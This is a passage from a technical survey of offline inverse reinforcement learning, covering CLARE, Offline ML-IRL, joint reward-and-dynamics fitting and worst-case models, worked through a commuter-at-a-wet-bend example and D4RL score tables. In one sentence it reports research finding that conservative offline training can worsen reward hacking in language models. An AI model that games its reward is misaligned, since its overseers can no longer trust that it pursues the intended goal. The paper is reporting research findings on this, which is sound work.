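MILO produces a policy and no reward that anyone could reuse. *CLARE* (2023) instead builds conservatism into the learned reward. Its algorithm fits an ensemble of dynamics models to all the data, gives each recorded state-action pair a weight β(s,a), and then alternates between two steps. It improves the policy in simulated runs of five steps that start from recorded states, and then adjusts the reward to lower the loss

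L(r) = Z E_ρ̂π[r] − E_ρ̃E[r] − E_ρ̃D[β(s,a) r(s,a)] + Z ψ(r)

Here ρ̂π is the learner's occupancy measure inside the model, ρ̃E is how often each pair occurs in the expert's data, and ρ̃D is how often it occurs in all the data. Z is one plus the average of β over all the data, and ψ is a penalty on large rewards. Minimising L lowers the reward of what the simulated learner does and raises the reward of what the expert did. The β term raises or lowers the reward of individual recorded pairs. If every β is zero, this is ordinary maximum-entropy IRL run inside the model. Otherwise, the algorithm steers the learner towards a target occupancy of (ρ̃E + βρ̃D)/Z.

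The weights come from a bound on how much worse the learner is than the expert in the real environment:

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ (2γ/(1−γ)) E_ρ̂π[TV(P, P̂)] + 2 TV(ρ̂π, ρ̃E) + 2 TV(ρ̃E, ρE)

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. At the bend, the TV between P and P̂ equals the error in the slip probability. The first term is the model's error on the pairs the simulated learner visits. The second is the difference between the learner's behaviour and the recorded expert's. The last is the sampling error in the expert's data, which the policy does not affect.

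Suppose a commuter spends 60% of the recorded time on the main road, 30% on bends and 10% on a gravel track, and the model is most accurate on the main road. If the learner moves a share m of its time from gravel to the main road, its behaviour differs from the expert's by m, which adds 2m to the bound. The move also reduces the model-error term by m times the difference in c between the two roads, where c is 2γ/(1−γ) times the model's error. It therefore lowers the bound only if c is more than 2 higher on gravel than on the main road. If it is, the best target is 70% main road, 30% bends and no gravel.

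With γ = 0.9, that threshold corresponds to an extra error of 0.11 in the predicted probabilities. With γ = 0.99, the value in CLARE's experiments, the corresponding error falls to 0.01, so the threshold would exclude even expert behaviour that the model predicts fairly well. The bound is also loose at this discount factor. The gap can never exceed 2, because J lies between −1 and 1, but an average model error of 0.01 alone adds 1.98 to the bound.

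The optimal weights produce this target. On the gravel track, β is −ρ̃E/ρ̃D, which cancels the expert's contribution to the loss. On the main road, β is positive and adds the share removed from the gravel track. On the bends, β is zero. With only the commuter's own data, the three weights would be −1, 0.17 and 0.

The true model error is unknown, so the practical version compares an estimate of it with a threshold u. Let D be the total number of recorded pairs and D_E the number from the expert. N′ is the number of recorded pairs below the threshold, and N″ is the number of expert pairs above it. Then β is

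- N″D/(N′D_E) for any pair at or below the threshold
- −D/D_E for an expert pair above it
- 0 for another agent's pair above it.

Suppose there are 5,000 pairs from the expert and 5,000 from a random agent, and the model's uncertainty is above the threshold for 1,000 of the expert's pairs and 3,000 of the random agent's. Pairs below the threshold then get a weight of 0.33, and expert pairs above it get −2. As a result, the target excludes the 1,000 uncertain expert pairs and gives 6.7% of its weight to the random agent's other 2,000 pairs, because the model predicts them well.

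CLARE's error estimate is a weak point. It uses the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state, which indicates missing data less reliably than disagreement between the networks does.

### CLARE's scores

*CLARE* tested the algorithm on D4RL, a collection of recordings from simulated robots. Each test used 10,000 state-action pairs, either all from an expert or split evenly between an expert and a medium or random agent. MOMAX, a baseline, runs an existing offline reinforcement learning method, COMBO, inside maximum-entropy IRL. The "other data" column gives the average score of the medium or random agent, or of the expert where there was no other agent.

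| Data | Robot | Other data | CLARE | IQ-Learn | Cloning | MOMAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and random | Walker2d | 1.9 | 2,873.8 | 256.9 | 17.8 | −525.4 |
| | Hopper | 18.4 | 1,891.5 | 523.6 | 110.2 | 0.7 |
| | Ant | −64.4 | 1,960.0 | −247.2 | −427.6 | 113.8 |
| | Half-Cheetah | −505.1 | 1,113.7 | 123.9 | −86.7 | −11.0 |
| Expert and medium | Walker2d | 3,496.3 | 3,613.4 | 1,676.8 | 1,674.2 | 19.6 |
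| | Hopper | 1,422.7 | 2,135.0 | 2,049.8 | 947.0 | 27.6 |
| | Ant | 3,969.0 | 3,879.4 | 222.2 | 2,146.0 | −33.2 |
| | Half-Cheetah | 4,667.8 | 4,888.6 | 2,957.7 | 2,375.0 | −0.2 |
| Expert only | Walker2d | 5,010.4 | 4,990.5 | 2,445.4 | 1,665.7 | 23.2 |
| | Hopper | 3,603.2 | 2,604.5 | 2,854.4 | 1,436.1 | 34.5 |
| | Ant | 5,172.8 | 3,940.3 | 375.4 | 1,797.9 | 48.1 |
| | Half-Cheetah | 10,748.7 | 4,975.1 | 3,750.5 | 242.4 | −0.4 |

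CLARE had the best score in every row except expert-only Hopper, where IQ-Learn beat it by 2,854.4 to 2,604.5. The large gaps in the top rows probably overstate CLARE's advantage, though. On Walker2d, cloning's score fell from 1,665.7 with expert data to 17.8 when random data replaced half of it, which suggests that the comparison methods copied the random agent's actions as if they were the expert's. An analyst who knows which transitions came from the expert would not train these methods to imitate the random ones.

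The random data also did little for CLARE itself. With 5,000 expert pairs alone, CLARE scored 2,858 on Walker2d and 1,714 on Half-Cheetah. With 5,000 random pairs added, it scored 2,974 and 1,114, and with 5,000 medium pairs added instead, it scored 3,613 and 4,889. Diverse data helped when the agent that collected it was good enough to reach states near the expert's.

The experimenters tried three values of u, on a scale from 0 to 1, and kept the best-scoring one for each dataset. On Walker2d with random data, the scores were 2,897 at 0.4, 2,990 at 0.6 and 1,083 at 0.8. Someone with only a fixed dataset can't run the policy to find out which value is best, so they should expect lower scores.

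MOMAX's near-zero scores are poor evidence about what happens without conservatism, because MOMAX uses COMBO, which is itself conservative. COMBO lowers the value of state-action pairs that the simulated learner visits but that are missing from the data. Removing only CLARE's weights was a cleaner test, and it lowered performance. But CLARE's policy training also includes a separate term that rewards copying recorded actions, so the weights aren't the only source of its conservatism.

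### Offline ML-IRL keeps the penalty separate

*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023) proposes Offline ML-IRL, which fits the dynamics model first and then solves two nested problems. The upper problem chooses the reward parameters θ that make the expert's recorded actions most probable:

maximise over θ: L(θ) = E_expert[ Σ_t γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ]

The lower problem finds the policy π_θ that maximises, inside the fixed model, the expected discounted total of

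r_θ(s,a) + U(s,a) + entropy

where U is a negative number that grows in size with the model's uncertainty. Solving the lower problem fully for every θ would be slow, so the algorithm alternates between improving the policy a little and taking one step on the reward. That step raises the reward of what the expert did and lowers the reward of what the simulated learner did.

The expert's record comes from the real dynamics P, but the policy comes from the model P-hat. To separate the two, write log π_θ as Q − V and replace Q with r + U + γE[V(s′)], where the expectation uses P-hat. Along the expert's path the V terms would cancel, as they do in IQ-Learn, if the model were exact. What remains is

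L(θ) = L̂(θ) + (γ/(1−γ)) E_ρE[ Σ_s′ V(s′) (P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)) ]

L̂(θ) = E_expert[ Σ_t γ^t (r_θ + U) ] − E[V(s₀)]

The algorithm maximises the surrogate L̂, which it can estimate from the data and the model. The other term, the error from using the wrong dynamics, is an average over the expert's occupancy. The paper uses this to prove that the data need to cover only the state-action pairs the expert visits. If the expert visits |Ω| pairs and |S_E| states, on the order of |Ω||S_E|/ε² transitions, times a logarithmic factor, are enough to bring the average model error down to ε.

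In the experiments, the dynamics model was trained on D4RL transitions and the reward on 5,000 expert steps. The medium data come from a half-trained agent, the replay data from all the transitions such an agent collected during training, and the medium-expert data from both a half-trained agent and an expert. ValueDICE is an imitation method that matches the expert's occupancy without a dynamics model.

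| Robot | Offline ML-IRL (medium / replay / medium-expert) | CLARE (same data) | Cloning | ValueDICE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,453 / 3,046 / 3,347 | 3,015 / 2,888 / 3,350 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,512 |
| Half-Cheetah | 7,641 / 9,237 / 11,231 | 841 / 437 / 623 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 12,175 |
| Walker2d | 3,989 / 3,995 / 4,201 | 237 / 292 / 960 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 5,384 |

Offline ML-IRL scored highest in every comparison on Half-Cheetah and Walker2d but in none on Hopper, where it did worse than behavior cloning on medium data. It did best with medium-expert data on all three robots, as expected from the coverage result.

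CLARE's scores here are far below those in its own paper. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* explains that CLARE imitates a poor agent when most of the data come from that agent. This can't be the whole explanation, because the medium agent averages about 4,668 on Half-Cheetah, and a learner that had copied it would have scored far more than CLARE's 841. CLARE also reached 4,978 in its own paper's tests, with 5,000 expert pairs and 50,000 medium ones. The rerun used a much larger set of diverse data, and the choice of threshold may also have mattered.

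To test the reward separately, the researchers learned it from medium-expert data, used it to label the transitions in the replay data, and trained a new policy on the labeled transitions. This policy performed about as well as Offline ML-IRL did when trained directly on the replay data (9,237 on Half-Cheetah). So the reward was useful on transitions from other agents. The robot and its physics stayed the same, so the test doesn't show that the reward would transfer to different dynamics.

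### What the coverage result leaves out

The coverage result concerns how well the learned policy predicts the expert's choices on average across the states the expert visits. It doesn't guarantee that the reward is right, even at those states.

Suppose a cautious commuter holds speed on 0.1% of visits to the wet bend, and the model's slip probability is 0.3 instead of 0.1. Because the commuter holds speed so rarely, this error adds almost nothing to the average and barely affects the likelihood, but the estimated reward gap is still wrong by 9 × 0.2 = 1.8. In the maximum-entropy model the expert has some chance of taking every action, so strictly speaking the "expert-visited" pairs include every pair the expert could reach. The theorem would then require many examples of even the rarest and most dangerous actions.

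The reward is even less certain in states that the expert never reaches. If the penalty also keeps the simulated learner out of such a state, neither half of the reward step adjusts the reward there directly, and the neural network extrapolates it from other states. The penalty prevents the learner from acting on errors in this extrapolation, but it does not reduce those errors or remove reward ambiguity.

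### Later methods

*BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) drops the dynamics model and makes the Q-function conservative instead. Each round fits Q to the current reward with an added term that lowers the Q-values of unrecorded actions, then resets the reward to Q(s,a) − γV(s′). The added term is the average of V(s) − Q(s,a) over the data, which is the loss that behavioural cloning minimises. Because the reward step only restates the Bellman equation, most of what the method learns comes from cloning, and on mixed data it would clone the other agents too. With one demonstration, it beat cloning and two other imitation methods on three of four simulated robots. Park did not compare it with CLARE or Offline ML-IRL, so it is unclear whether dropping the dynamics model is an improvement.

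Research on penalties also continues in ordinary offline reinforcement learning. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) interprets an uncertainty penalty as a soft form of planning for the worst model that fits the data, and proposes dropping the penalty. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the model against the policy to make the policy robust to worst-case dynamics. *RENEW* (2026) aims to use preferences to repair an exploited model.

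### Does a conservative reward still describe the expert?

The main objection to CLARE is that its reward mixes what the expert valued with what the data happened to omit. If ψ is the sum of squared rewards, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

r(s,a) = ½ [target occupancy − learner's occupancy in the model]

Suppose the simulated learner copies the commuter exactly, with 60% of its time on the main road, 30% on bends and 10% on gravel. CLARE's target is 70%, 30% and 0%, so the rewards are 0.05 for the main road, 0 for bends and −0.05 for gravel. Anyone who read these rewards as the commuter's preferences would conclude that the commuter dislikes gravel, even though they chose to drive on it. If other drivers later recorded enough trips on gravel to improve the model, the negative reward would disappear without any new evidence about the commuter.

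Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL shares part of this problem, because it lowers the reward of anything the simulated learner does that is missing from the expert's record, whether the expert avoided it or had no occasion to do it. CLARE also discards some of the expert's own choices and rewards other agents' actions because the model predicts them well.

Offline ML-IRL distorts the reward in the opposite direction. For the original commuter, who slows down 90% of the time, suppose the penalty is −1 for holding speed and zero for slowing down. With the values of a skid and the open road fixed as before, the Q gap of 2.197 now consists of the reward gap, 0.9 for the risk of skidding and 1 for the penalty. The estimated reward gap is therefore 0.297 instead of 1.297, because the penalty, which reflects the analyst's lack of data, now accounts for some of the commuter's caution. If the analyst later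 uses this reward without the penalty, the predicted chance of slowing down falls from 90% to 77%.

Despite this objection, a conservative reward doesn't have to be accurate to guide learning safely. A learner that can't test an unfamiliar action has good reason to avoid it, whatever the expert thought of it. *CLARE* also trained a new policy in the real simulator using only the learned reward. Learning worked well and was more stable than with the true reward, which the paper attributes to the learned reward's built-in caution. This is good evidence that the reward is useful for training a policy in the same environment.

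It is much weaker support for other uses. Someone who wants to know what the expert values, or to check whether a system has learned the right goals, needs to know whether a low reward means that the expert avoided a state or that there is no data on it. A conservative reward gives the same number in both cases. If the learner moves to an environment with different dynamics, the reward will still discourage visiting states the old model predicted badly, even if those states are now safe and well understood.

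A conservative policy can also be a drawback if the learner later continues training in the real environment. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Conservatism* that such a policy avoids the uncertain states near the expert's path, so it never collects the data that would improve the model there. Their method, RECON, keeps a conservative policy for the task and trains a second policy to explore. The second policy gets a bonus for reaching uncertain states from which the conservative policy can still return to expert-like behaviour, which RECON checks by simulating five more steps. It acts for 150 steps of a 500-step episode. RECON outperformed earlier methods on simulated movement, navigation and manipulation tasks, but it requires an environment where exploring is acceptable. In language models, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that more conservative offline training can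 make reward hacking worse during later online training.

It is usually better to keep the reward and the penalty separate. Kang notes that conservatism is independent of how the reward is estimated, so an analyst could add it to any offline IRL method. The analyst can then estimate the reward without a penalty, report its uncertainty, and apply the penalty only when training a policy. The penalty can shrink as new transitions arrive, while the reward estimate changes only if the new data improve the dynamics model or show more of the expert's choices.

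*Reward Compatibility* (2025) offers another way to separate them for problems with finite sets of states and actions. Its algorithm calculates how far the expert falls short of the best possible performance under a candidate reward, using both the most and the least favourable dynamics that fit the data. Suppose a commuter always slows down at the wet bend, nobody has recorded a car holding speed there, and the candidate reward gives 0.5 more for holding speed than for slowing down. If every car that held speed would skid, slowing down is optimal and the shortfall is 0. If none would, the shortfall is 0.5 per visit. An analyst who tolerates a shortfall of 0.2 would report that the reward fits in the best case and fails in the worst, and that data on cars holding speed at the bend are needed to tell which case applies.

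## Estimating the reward and the dynamics from the same choices

Two-stage fitting learns the dynamics from recorded transitions and the reward from recorded choices. But choices are also evidence about the dynamics. A driver who slows down for a bend every wet morning probably thinks it is slippery, and is probably right if they know the road well. Joint fitting uses this evidence by updating the dynamics model and the reward in the same training run.

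The evidence is indirect because the commuter acts on beliefs about the road. The true dynamics, P, determine how often cars slip. The expert plans with believed dynamics, P_A, which are transition probabilities that may be wrong. Economists usually assume that P_A equals P and call this rational expectations. Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption.

### Preferences and beliefs that predict the same choices

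The commuter's Q-values depend on the believed slip probability, so p in the equation for the wet bend should really be the commuter's belief. With the values of a skid and the open road fixed as before, a commuter who slows down 90% of the time satisfies

reward gap + 9p = 2.197

Every pair of numbers on this line fits the recorded choices equally well. But the pairs lead to different predictions if the city resurfaces the bend and the commuter learns that cars no longer slip there.

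| Reward gap | Believed slip probability | Slows down on the old surface | Slows down on the new surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.197 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.297 | 0.1 | 90% | 79% |
| 0 | 0.244 | 90% | 50% |
| −6.803 | 1 | 90% | 0.1% |

The commuter in the first row dislikes speed and thinks the bend is perfectly safe. The commuter in the third row has no preference about speed and slows down only because they fear a skid. Watching more wet mornings would locate the line more precisely, but would not show which point on it describes the commuter.

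*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the same trade-off exists in every problem. Take any reward that explains the behaviour under dynamics P, and replace P with some other dynamics P′. Adding

−γ ( E_P′[V(s′)] − E_P[V(s′)] )

to the reward of each state-action pair leaves the Q-function, the value function and the policy unchanged. This is a further ambiguity on top of the one that remains when the dynamics are known.

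Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns in a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, even when the reward of one action is known in each state. The expert's policy supplies only 10 independent probabilities to estimate them from. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a broader 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, that it is generally impossible to infer from behaviour alone both a person's reward and how the person turns rewards into actions. An analyst has to assume one of the two or learn it from other data.

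Recorded slips at the bend can supply the missing number only if the commuter's belief is accurate. If the belief might be wrong, the analyst needs a prior on it or some independent knowledge of the reward.

### Fitting choices and transitions together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out the joint problem with separate parameters for the reward, the expert's beliefs and the true dynamics. Their method, SERD, maximises the log-likelihood of everything in the record:

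Σ [ log π(a|s) + log P(s′|s,a) ]

The first term depends on the reward and the beliefs, because those determine the policy. The second depends only on the true dynamics.

To improve the fit by gradient ascent, the algorithm needs to know how a small change in any parameter θ affects the policy. In the maximum-entropy model this is

∂ log π(a|s) = ∂Q(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) ∂Q(s,b)

where ∂ means the derivative with respect to θ. An action becomes more likely if the change raises its Q-value by more than the average for that state. Differentiating the soft Bellman equation gives the change in Q:

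∂Q(s,a) = ∂r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ ∂P_A(s′|s,a) V(s′) + γ Σ_s′ P_A(s′|s,a) Σ_b π(b|s′) ∂Q(s′,b)

The first part is the effect on the immediate reward, the second is the effect of making some next states more likely than others, and the third carries effects back from later states. Herman and colleagues prove that repeatedly substituting an estimate of ∂Q into the right-hand side converges to the only solution. Each round of their algorithm solves for Q, then for ∂Q, and then takes one step on all the parameters.

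At the wet bend, raising p by a small amount changes the Q gap nine times as much as raising the reward gap by the same amount. With equal step sizes, the choice term therefore always moves the estimate of p nine times as far as the estimate of the reward gap. If both estimates started at zero, gradient ascent would stop at a reward gap of 0.03 and a slip probability of 0.24. It would attribute nearly all of the commuter's caution to the road, only because of the starting point and the units.

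If the analyst assumes that belief and truth are equal, the recorded slips determine p. Joint fitting then gives the same answer as two-stage fitting at this bend, because some reward gap matches the choices whatever p is. The choices add information about the dynamics only if something restricts the reward.

One such restriction is that the same reward applies in several situations. Suppose the commuter's reward gap is also 1.297 on dry mornings, when cars cannot slip and the commuter knows it. The commuter then slows down on 79% of dry mornings and 90% of wet ones. The Q gap is 0.9 larger on wet mornings, so 9p = 0.9. The analyst can therefore infer that p = 0.1 without observing any slips. With 1,000 mornings of each kind, the standard error of p is 0.030 from the slips alone, 0.015 from the choices alone and 0.013 from both. The choices give a more precise estimate than the slips here,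 provided that the commuter's belief is accurate.

### Herman and colleagues' experiments

The experiments had this favourable structure. Herman and colleagues divided a satellite image into a grid and simulated an agent travelling to a goal. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and sent the agent to the left or right with probability 0.1 each. In forest, the probability of success was only 0.3. The agent therefore had to choose between short cuts through the forest and longer but more reliable routes around it.

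The reward had two weights, one for the brightness of the image, which favoured roads, and one for reaching the goal. The dynamics had 45 parameters, shared across all forest squares or all open squares. Two reward weights were too few to account for every detour, so detours around the forest were evidence that moving through it was unreliable.

In experiments, SERD estimated the dynamics and the policy more accurately than two-stage fitting and relative entropy IRL did, especially with few demonstrations. It also assigned a higher likelihood to new demonstrations from the true agent, and this difference was statistically significant with more than three demonstrations.

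To test transfer, the researchers applied the learned reward and dynamics to a second satellite image and computed a new policy there. SERD again predicted the true agent's behaviour best, and its advantage was clearly significant once it had more than 12 demonstrations. Forest and open ground had the same dynamics in both images, so the test covered a new terrain layout but not new dynamics.

In all these experiments, the simulated expert knew the true dynamics, and the algorithm used one set of parameters for both the true dynamics and the expert's belief about them. The results are good evidence that joint fitting reduces the amount of data needed when the expert is well informed. They don't show that joint fitting can detect a mistaken belief, although the general formulation allows for one.

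### Inferring beliefs when the reward is known

If the analyst already knows the reward, they can instead infer a person's beliefs about the dynamics from that person's choices. A commuter with a known reward gap of 1.297 who slows down 90% of the time must believe that the slip probability is 0.1. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study that applied this reasoning to professional tennis players. It assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then inferred how the servers thought the direction of each serve affected their chances of winning.

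Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a version for larger problems. They collect demonstrations on several tasks with known rewards and assume that the person has the same beliefs in all of them. The algorithm then minimises

−Σ log π(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s,a)²

δ(s,a) = Q(s,a) − E[r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from the believed dynamics

The first term fits a separate Q-function for each task to the person's choices. The second, weighted by ρ, penalises violations of the soft Bellman equation. This penalty ties the Q-functions to a single set of believed dynamics without requiring a planning problem to be solved at every step.

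Even with a known reward, one task is not enough to infer what a person believes about the dynamics, because their choices could fit a model in which every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues found that demonstrations on more tasks made the inferred beliefs more accurate. In some cases it also helped to assume that the person was confused only about which button does what, so that every outcome they expected was one that some button could produce.

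They then tested whether the inferred beliefs help to recover an unknown reward. In a simulated grid, the agent had mixed up the controls, so that it might press "left" expecting to go up. Standard IRL, which assumed that the agent knew the controls, failed to learn the reward. It succeeded when the researchers first inferred the agent's beliefs from tasks with known rewards. A variant of SERD that learned beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this two-step method, as expected from the trade-off at the bend.

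Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds unaided and 45 with assistance, in an order that varied between participants. The model of the game fitted to the players' choices ran more slowly than the real game. The assistance program used this model to work out where the player expected each action to lead, then chose the action that would lead there in the real game.

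Assisted players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This shows that the inferred model was useful, but it is weaker evidence that the players believed the game was slow. Players who knew its true speed but couldn't react in time might have made similar choices. Assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped any player. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The beliefs they inferred in the continuous tasks had at most seven parameters, and they say that larger models would need better regularisation.

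More recent theory shows how much an agent's behaviour can reveal when its goals are known. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any sequence of up to n subgoals, and whose chance of success is at least 1−δ times the best possible. They prove that its policy determines every transition probability P to within

√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

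For a transition with probability 0.1 and an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.045. If the agent is competent only at goals it can achieve in one step, its policy contains no information about the dynamics. The method offers the agent choices between many different goals, which provides much more information than observing one commuter with one unknown goal.

### A prior on the accuracy of the expert's beliefs

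*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) returns to the case in which both the reward and the beliefs are unknown. It uses a single dynamics model, P̂, for the expert's beliefs, with a prior that favours models under which the recorded transitions are likely. The joint objective, averaged over the data, is

maximise over r and P̂: log π(a|s) + λ log P̂(s′|s,a)

where π is the best entropy-regularised policy for r under P̂. The weight λ expresses how accurate the analyst thinks the expert's beliefs are. A λ of 1 gives Herman and colleagues' objective with belief and truth equal.

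The effect of λ is easiest to see when the expert is wrong about the dynamics. Suppose the commuter believes that the slip probability on wet mornings is 0.2 when it is 0.1, and has a reward gap of 1.297 in all weather. The commuter then slows down on 95.7% of wet mornings and 78.5% of dry ones. With 1,000 mornings of each kind, and slips on 10% of the wet mornings when the commuter held speed, the joint objective gives these estimates.

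| Weight on transitions | Estimated slip probability | Estimated reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.19 | 1.31 |
| λ = 10 | 0.15 | 1.41 |
| λ = 100 | 0.11 | 1.51 |
| Two-stage fitting | 0.10 | 1.53 |

As λ rises, the model describes the road more accurately but the commuter's beliefs less accurately. It then explains less of the commuter's extra caution, so the analyst attributes some of the caution to a dislike of speed when it really comes from the false belief. A low λ gives nearly the right reward in this example, but only because the dry mornings reveal the reward separately. It also gives a model that exaggerates the danger, and a learner trained in that model will share the commuter's mistake.

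A low λ can cause a different problem when the reward is flexible. The choice term in the objective improves if P̂ predicts better next states after the expert's actions and worse ones after the learner's. When the recorded transitions have little weight, fitting the choices can therefore lead P̂ to predict falsely favourable outcomes for the expert's actions.

The paper shows this on a grid of 25 squares where the expert walks from one corner to the opposite one. With λ = 0.001, the learned model allowed impossible diagonal moves, most of them towards the goal. The researchers expressed the reward as a probability for each square, which should have been 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The estimated probability at the goal was 0.21 with λ = 0.001, 0.43 with λ = 0.5 and 0.41 with λ = 10. Two-stage fitting gave 0.36. A moderate or strong prior therefore helped in this test, where the expert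 knew the environment.

### How a strong prior leads to worst-case dynamics

The paper's main theoretical finding is that a large λ makes the learner cautious without any explicit penalty. The argument begins with the same decomposition of the expert's discounted log-likelihood that Offline ML-IRL uses, without the uncertainty penalty. One part is the expert's total reward minus the starting value, E[V(s₀)]. The other is the error from using P̂ instead of P along the expert's path. If ε is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and P̂ there, the size of this error is at most

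γR_max √(2ε) / (1−γ)²

where R_max is the largest absolute reward plus the logarithm of the number of actions. A large λ keeps ε small, because the data include the expert's transitions. The error is then negligible and the analyst can drop it.

The dynamics model appears in the remaining expression only through −E[V(s₀)]. V(s₀) is the most reward and entropy that any policy could collect under P̂, so maximising the likelihood over P̂ means choosing the model in which the best policy does as badly as possible. The prior keeps the model close to the recorded transitions where they exist, but nothing constrains it elsewhere. The learner therefore plans as if the worst outcomes that the data allow will happen.

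Suppose a commuter slowed down on all of ten wet mornings, and there is no record of any car holding speed. The transition term does not depend on p, whatever the value of λ, and the choice term improves as p rises, so the fit moves towards p = 1, where a skid is certain. The learner therefore slows down, which is the safe decision given the data.

With p = 1, however, the fear of skidding alone adds 9 to the Q gap. A commuter with a reward gap of zero would slow down more than 99.9% of the time, and even one with a gap of −5, who enjoys speed a great deal, would do so 98% of the time. Ten mornings of slowing down can hardly distinguish between these two rewards. Using worst-case dynamics thus affects the reward estimate in the same way as Offline ML-IRL's penalty, because both attribute the expert's caution to a danger that the analyst has only assumed.

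### BM-IRL and RM-IRL

The paper presents two algorithms based on the joint objective. Both begin by fitting an ensemble of dynamics models to the recorded transitions, then cycle through updates to the policy, the reward and the dynamics.

In Bayesian model-based IRL (BM-IRL), each cycle has these steps:

1. Improve the learner's policy and Q-function inside the current dynamics model.
2. Start two sets of simulated runs from recorded states, one with the expert's recorded action and one with an action chosen by the learner. The learner's policy controls every later step in both.
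3. Take one step on the reward, raising it along the first set of runs and lowering it along the second.
4. Take several steps on the dynamics. These raise the value of predicted next states in the first set, lower it in the second, and keep the recorded transitions likely.

Robust model-based IRL (RM-IRL) is a simpler version for large λ. It replaces the first set of simulated runs with the expert's actual trajectories. Apart from fitting the recorded transitions, its dynamics update only lowers the value of the states the learner is predicted to reach. In the experiments, both algorithms gave the recorded transitions 100 times as much weight as the terms that change predicted values.

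The paper also bounds the difference in performance between learner and expert in the real environment:

|J(learner) − J(expert)| ≤ ε_π/(1−γ) + γ(C+1)R_max √(2ε) / (1−γ)²

Here ε_π is the average negative log-probability of the expert's actions under the learned policy, and ε is the model's average error on the expert's path, as before. C is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's.

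The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, C = 4 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the model term alone allows a gap of 70, while no policy's total discounted reward can exceed 100. More importantly, like the earlier bounds that depend on coverage, it gives no guarantee if the learner reaches a state the expert never visits. The case for robustness in such states depends on the worst-case argument and the experiments.

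The experiments used the same three simulated robots and types of diverse data as the Offline ML-IRL tests, with 10 expert trajectories. The comparison scores for Offline ML-IRL, CLARE, cloning and ValueDICE came from the Offline ML-IRL paper. The two new algorithms beat the earlier methods in six of the nine combinations of robot and dataset, and came very close to the best in two more. Most methods scored about the same on Hopper, and the differences were larger on Half-Cheetah and Walker2d.

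Offline ML-IRL, which uses an uncertainty penalty, was clearly better on Half-Cheetah with replay data. The researchers suggest that those data covered the expert's path poorly and so made the worst-case model too pessimistic. BM-IRL had a higher average than RM-IRL in seven of the nine settings, but its performance was less stable during training and could alternate between near-expert and mediocre.

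These results from 2023 show that worst-case dynamics can compete with a hand-designed penalty. The approach still requires tuning, since too little weight on the worst-case term led to severe model exploitation. The results also provide little evidence about inferring beliefs, because the experts were policies trained for these robots, with no deliberately false belief to detect, and the scores measured the learner's performance instead of the accuracy of the reward.

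### Worst-case models since 2025

Much of the later work on worst-case models comes from offline reinforcement learning, where the data include rewards. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* sets up a game between the policy and the model in which the policy moves first. Its method, ROMBRL, outperformed earlier ones on 12 robot tasks with added noise and three fusion reactor control tasks. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) describes earlier methods that train the dynamics model with the same kind of two-part loss as RM-IRL. As an alternative, it proposes robust value-aware model learning, which uses adaptive weights.

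*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) brings the idea back to imitation from a fixed dataset. It infers the task with the smallest worst-case imitation error across all transition models within a given total variation distance of the original dynamics. At the bend, if the original slip probability is 0.1, a distance of 0.05 allows slip probabilities from 0.05 to 0.15. This limit rules out models in which a skid is certain, but someone has to choose how large it is.

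*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) extends a similar game to learning dynamics and rewards together. It bounds the error in a policy's value by the combined error of the two models on the data. An IRL analyst cannot measure the reward part of that error because the data contain no rewards.

### When to fit jointly

Joint fitting is most useful when the expert knows the environment well, transitions are scarce, and a simple reward applies across many situations. An experienced driver's choices at dozens of bends can then reveal which bends are slippery before the data include enough slips to show it. If the reward can differ at every bend, joint fitting adds little where there are transition data and gives only a pessimistic guess about the dynamics where there are none.

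If the expert may be mistaken, neither a strong prior nor two-stage fitting is a safe way to interpret the reward. For example, suppose the commuter has no preference about speed but believes that the slip probability is 0.244. An analyst who uses the true figure of 0.1 will report a reward gap of 1.297, a preference for driving slowly that the commuter doesn't have. After resurfacing, the analyst will predict that the commuter slows down 79% of the time instead of 50%. A weak prior doesn't solve this, because the choices at a single bend fit every point on the line.

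The analyst can instead report all the explanations that fit the observed choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes this approach to an agent's model of the world and examines which actions the agent might take in new conditions under any of the models that fit its past behaviour. For the commuter on the new surface, the probability of slowing down could be anywhere from 0.1% to 90%, unless the analyst can rule out some beliefs.

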